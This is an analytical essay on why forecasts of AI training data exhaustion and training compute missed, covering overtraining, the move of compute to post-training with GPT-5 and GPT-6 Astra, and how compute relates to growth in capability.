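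Both findings show that filtered web pages can replace books and that compute spent on repeated passes can replace fresh text. The 2022 forecast let the ratio of data to compute vary, but it went wrong by holding the mix of data types fixed. Villalobos and colleagues had listed better filtering among the developments that could upset their forecast. They didn't assign it a probability, so it didn't affect their interval, which ended in 2025.

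A change in the other direction brings the date forward. Developers who expect heavy use train smaller models on more text than the compute-optimal ratio recommends, which Epoch AI calls overtraining. If they use $f$ times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, a run with training compute $C$ needs

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20fC}{6}}$$

tokens, so the compute at which a run uses all available text is inversely proportional to $f$. With compute-optimal training, Epoch AI expected the stock to suffice for a run of $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP, in 2028. At $f = 5$ the date becomes 2027, and at $f = 100$ it becomes 2025. To find out how far developers might go, Epoch AI built a simple model of their revenues and costs, and found that up to 100-fold overtraining could be profitable, depending on how demand responds to better models. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was overtrained about tenfold.

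As of July 2026, the largest training run of known size was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If all of that compute had gone into training on text, a compute-optimal run would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, or 14% of the estimated stock of public text. Tenfold overtraining would have needed 43% of the stock, and hundredfold overtraining 136% (own calculation). Among the policies Epoch AI considered, only hundredfold overtraining, the most extreme, would use up the stock in a run of this size.

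Elon Musk claimed in 2025 that AI training had exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this and points out that almost all of today's models learned from the public web. Villalobos and colleagues' 2024 revision of their paper estimated that social media and private messages could bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens. That would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and training on private messages would gravely violate privacy.

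Developers can still make progress after fresh text runs out by enlarging their models. Epoch AI calculates that with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could eventually deliver as much as a compute-optimal run with about 100 times the compute. With both exponents at 0.35, the ceiling is about 52 times (own calculation). If proportions were strictly fixed, larger models would bring no gain. The ceiling also assumes that methods don't change. Leading labs have so far spent far more on compute than on data, but Epoch AI expects a data shortage to reverse this, with money going to better synthetic data and more data-efficient training.

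### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

Forecasters of training compute faced a larger change, in the mix of pre-training and post-training. Each of OpenAI's numbered GPT models had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

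Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the reversal. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. By a rough estimate, these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that used to need \$200 million of pre-training and \$2 million of post-training now needs \$20 million of pre-training and the same \$2 million of post-training.

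Those figures assume that the method improves while spending on post-training stays the same, so re-optimising the mix would save even more. If performance depends on the product of the two kinds of compute, which is the simplest reading of "equally useful", the cheapest mix is an even split. The cost then falls from \$22 million to about \$13 million (own calculation). A lab that kept the old 100-to-1 mix would spend five times as much as necessary.

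OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks this was because the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's weakness there as "a big disaster". OpenAI could move compute into post-training quickly on a small model but not on a large one, so the short-run elasticity was lower than the long-run one.

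GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as a scaling-law extrapolation predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted the relation between pre-training compute and benchmark scores to eight Llama 3 models and extended it from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute. So a forecaster could have correctly predicted what ten times the pre-training compute would achieve and still have wrongly predicted that labs would keep paying for such increases.

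*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that land, energy, construction and regulation would limit the supply of chips, so that most further gains would come from software. OpenAI's training runs stopped growing one model earlier, with GPT-5 itself, and for a different reason, since the company's compute was still expanding rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025. (The \$5 billion includes \$1 billion that OpenAI recorded as amortised research compute, which Epoch AI doubles on the assumption that the company spreads the cost over two years.) GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less.

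### What GPT-6 did to the trend

In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. It predicted that GPT-6 would use much more than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of data or reinforcement learning environments got in the way. By one estimate, labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months (own calculation). From then on, a lab could expand post-training only about as fast as its whole compute budget. A forecast that extrapolated the shift toward post-training would therefore have been as wrong as one that assumed a fixed mix.

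OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI president Greg Brockman called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run took 90 to 120 days and cost \$500 million to \$1 billion. It names no source for the duration, and it calculates the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours and a rental price of \$2.50 to \$3.50 per chip-hour.

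OpenAI doesn't seem to have published Astra's training compute in FLOP, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. The Blackwell chips OpenAI used perform about two and a half times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. If they achieved 40% of their peak rate, the run took $8\times10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP (own calculation). GPT-4.5 used ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, so Transformer puts GPT-4.5 at about $10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's prediction was therefore very likely right, even if the estimate for Astra is three times too high.

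Astra thus used roughly as much training compute as the old pattern implied for GPT-5, but arrived about a year late. It is also below the industry trend. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give $3.3\times10^{27}$ FLOP by September 2026, three to four times the estimate for Astra (own calculation). Another developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing it.

Whether the trend in training compute held depends on which models are counted. In 2022, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and found 4.1-fold growth. But the models trained with the most compute were not always the best. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less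 than three times GPT-4's training compute. The trend for the largest runs, fivefold growth a year, would have implied about 56 times. A forecaster who applied that trend to the best models would have overestimated the compute of most of them by a factor of more than 18.

Capability grew faster over the same period than before. METR found that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The next table compares this growth with what a forecaster would have predicted for the two and a half years after GPT-4 (own calculation). The first two rows assume, following Whitfill and colleagues, that 1% more effective compute raises the horizon by 0.45% and that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year.

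| Basis of the forecast | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Training compute grows 56-fold, as in the trend | 25-fold |
| Training compute grows 3-fold, as in most leading models | 7-fold |
| The horizon doubles every seven months, its pace over 2019–2025 | 20-fold |
| METR's measured pace since 2023 | 125-fold |

Knowing the true training compute would have made the capability forecast worse. The forecaster who expected 56 times the compute overestimated it badly, but the excess stood in for gains that labs were getting from post-training and better data. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's guess for all of training, the row with threefold compute would give 22-fold, still much too low. The relation itself is uncertain, so the exact size of the gap means little, but a forecast based on compute would be expected to come out too low when the mix shifts away from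 compute.

### Remedies for a changing mix

Forecasting capability directly avoids having to choose an input. In the comparison above, extrapolating the seven-month doubling time does about as well as the forecast with 56 times the compute and much better than the one with the true compute. It would still have predicted the 125-fold gain about 19 months too late (own calculation). The test also relies on hindsight, because METR had not yet published any time horizons when GPT-4 came out. And forecasters can't tell from a capability trend alone that its causes are changing, which is why Whitfill and colleagues built their model of compute slowdowns.

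Their own solution is to add up OpenAI's compute for experiments and for training, so a smaller final run like GPT-5's doesn't lower the total if the lab uses the chips for experiments instead. This total grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon from 2018 to 2025. However, it leaves out inference, so it wouldn't reflect a shift of compute from training to longer reasoning when models are used.

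Refitting the model after each change is easy for the ratio of tokens to parameters. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for it, their line fitted the known results slightly better, though that doesn't show that it would predict new ones better. For post-training, there is little data to refit with. Epoch AI bases its estimate of a tenfold saving on limited data and warns that the size depends on the benchmark. It is also unclear whether a small model's training compute should include the large model's when the large model writes its training text.

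A refitted forecast also takes time to replace the old one. In April 2024, Stanford University's AI Index, a widely read annual report, still included the older data forecast, in which developers could run out of text within months. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported at the same time that Epoch AI had already revised that forecast and now expected public text to last another five or six years.

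Averaging over several mixes at least shows how uncertain a forecast is. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of when training will use up the stock of public human text combined two projections of dataset growth, one based on past growth and one on projected compute. Epoch separately showed that the date moves between 2025 and 2030 depending on how much models are overtrained. The forecast's 80% interval, 2026 to 2032, began only recently, so it is too early to judge the result. The 2022 forecast also used two projections, which gave almost the same date for high-quality text. Judged by the 2024 estimate, both were about four years too early because they assumed the same small stock of text and a single pass over it.
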